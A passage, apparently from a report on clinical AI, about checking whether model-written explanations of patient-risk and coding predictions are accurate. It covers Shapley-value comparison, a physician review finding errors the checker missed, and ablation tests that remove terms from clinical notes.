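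For a real patient who has not had a brain scan, Kamalov suggests running the prediction with a hypothetical result, since there is no hidden result to restore. This would show how a given result could change the prediction, but not what the actual result will be.

The checking program also has to find the claims it checks. Many explanations stated that a particular result raised or lowered the risk, and the program compared these statements with Shapley values, the attribution scores given to the language models. Annotation reviewed by a physician found at least one wrong direction or false fact about the patient in 27 of 50 sampled explanations. The program caught none of them. It searched for claims within single sentences, but the explanations often put the direction in a heading or a list. By a more thorough measure, the correction loop hardly improved the accuracy of these claims, from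 87% with the first set of instructions to 88% with the loop.

Explanations of predictions from clinical notes are easier to check in one respect, because the evidence is already in the text. If a written explanation claims that a code for urinary tract infection rests on the listed diagnosis, software can remove every mention of that diagnosis, run the coding model again and see whether the code's probability falls. It can then repeat the test by removing ciprofloxacin instead. If the model drops the code only when ciprofloxacin is removed, the explanation is wrong about the model, even if the quoted diagnosis supports the code.
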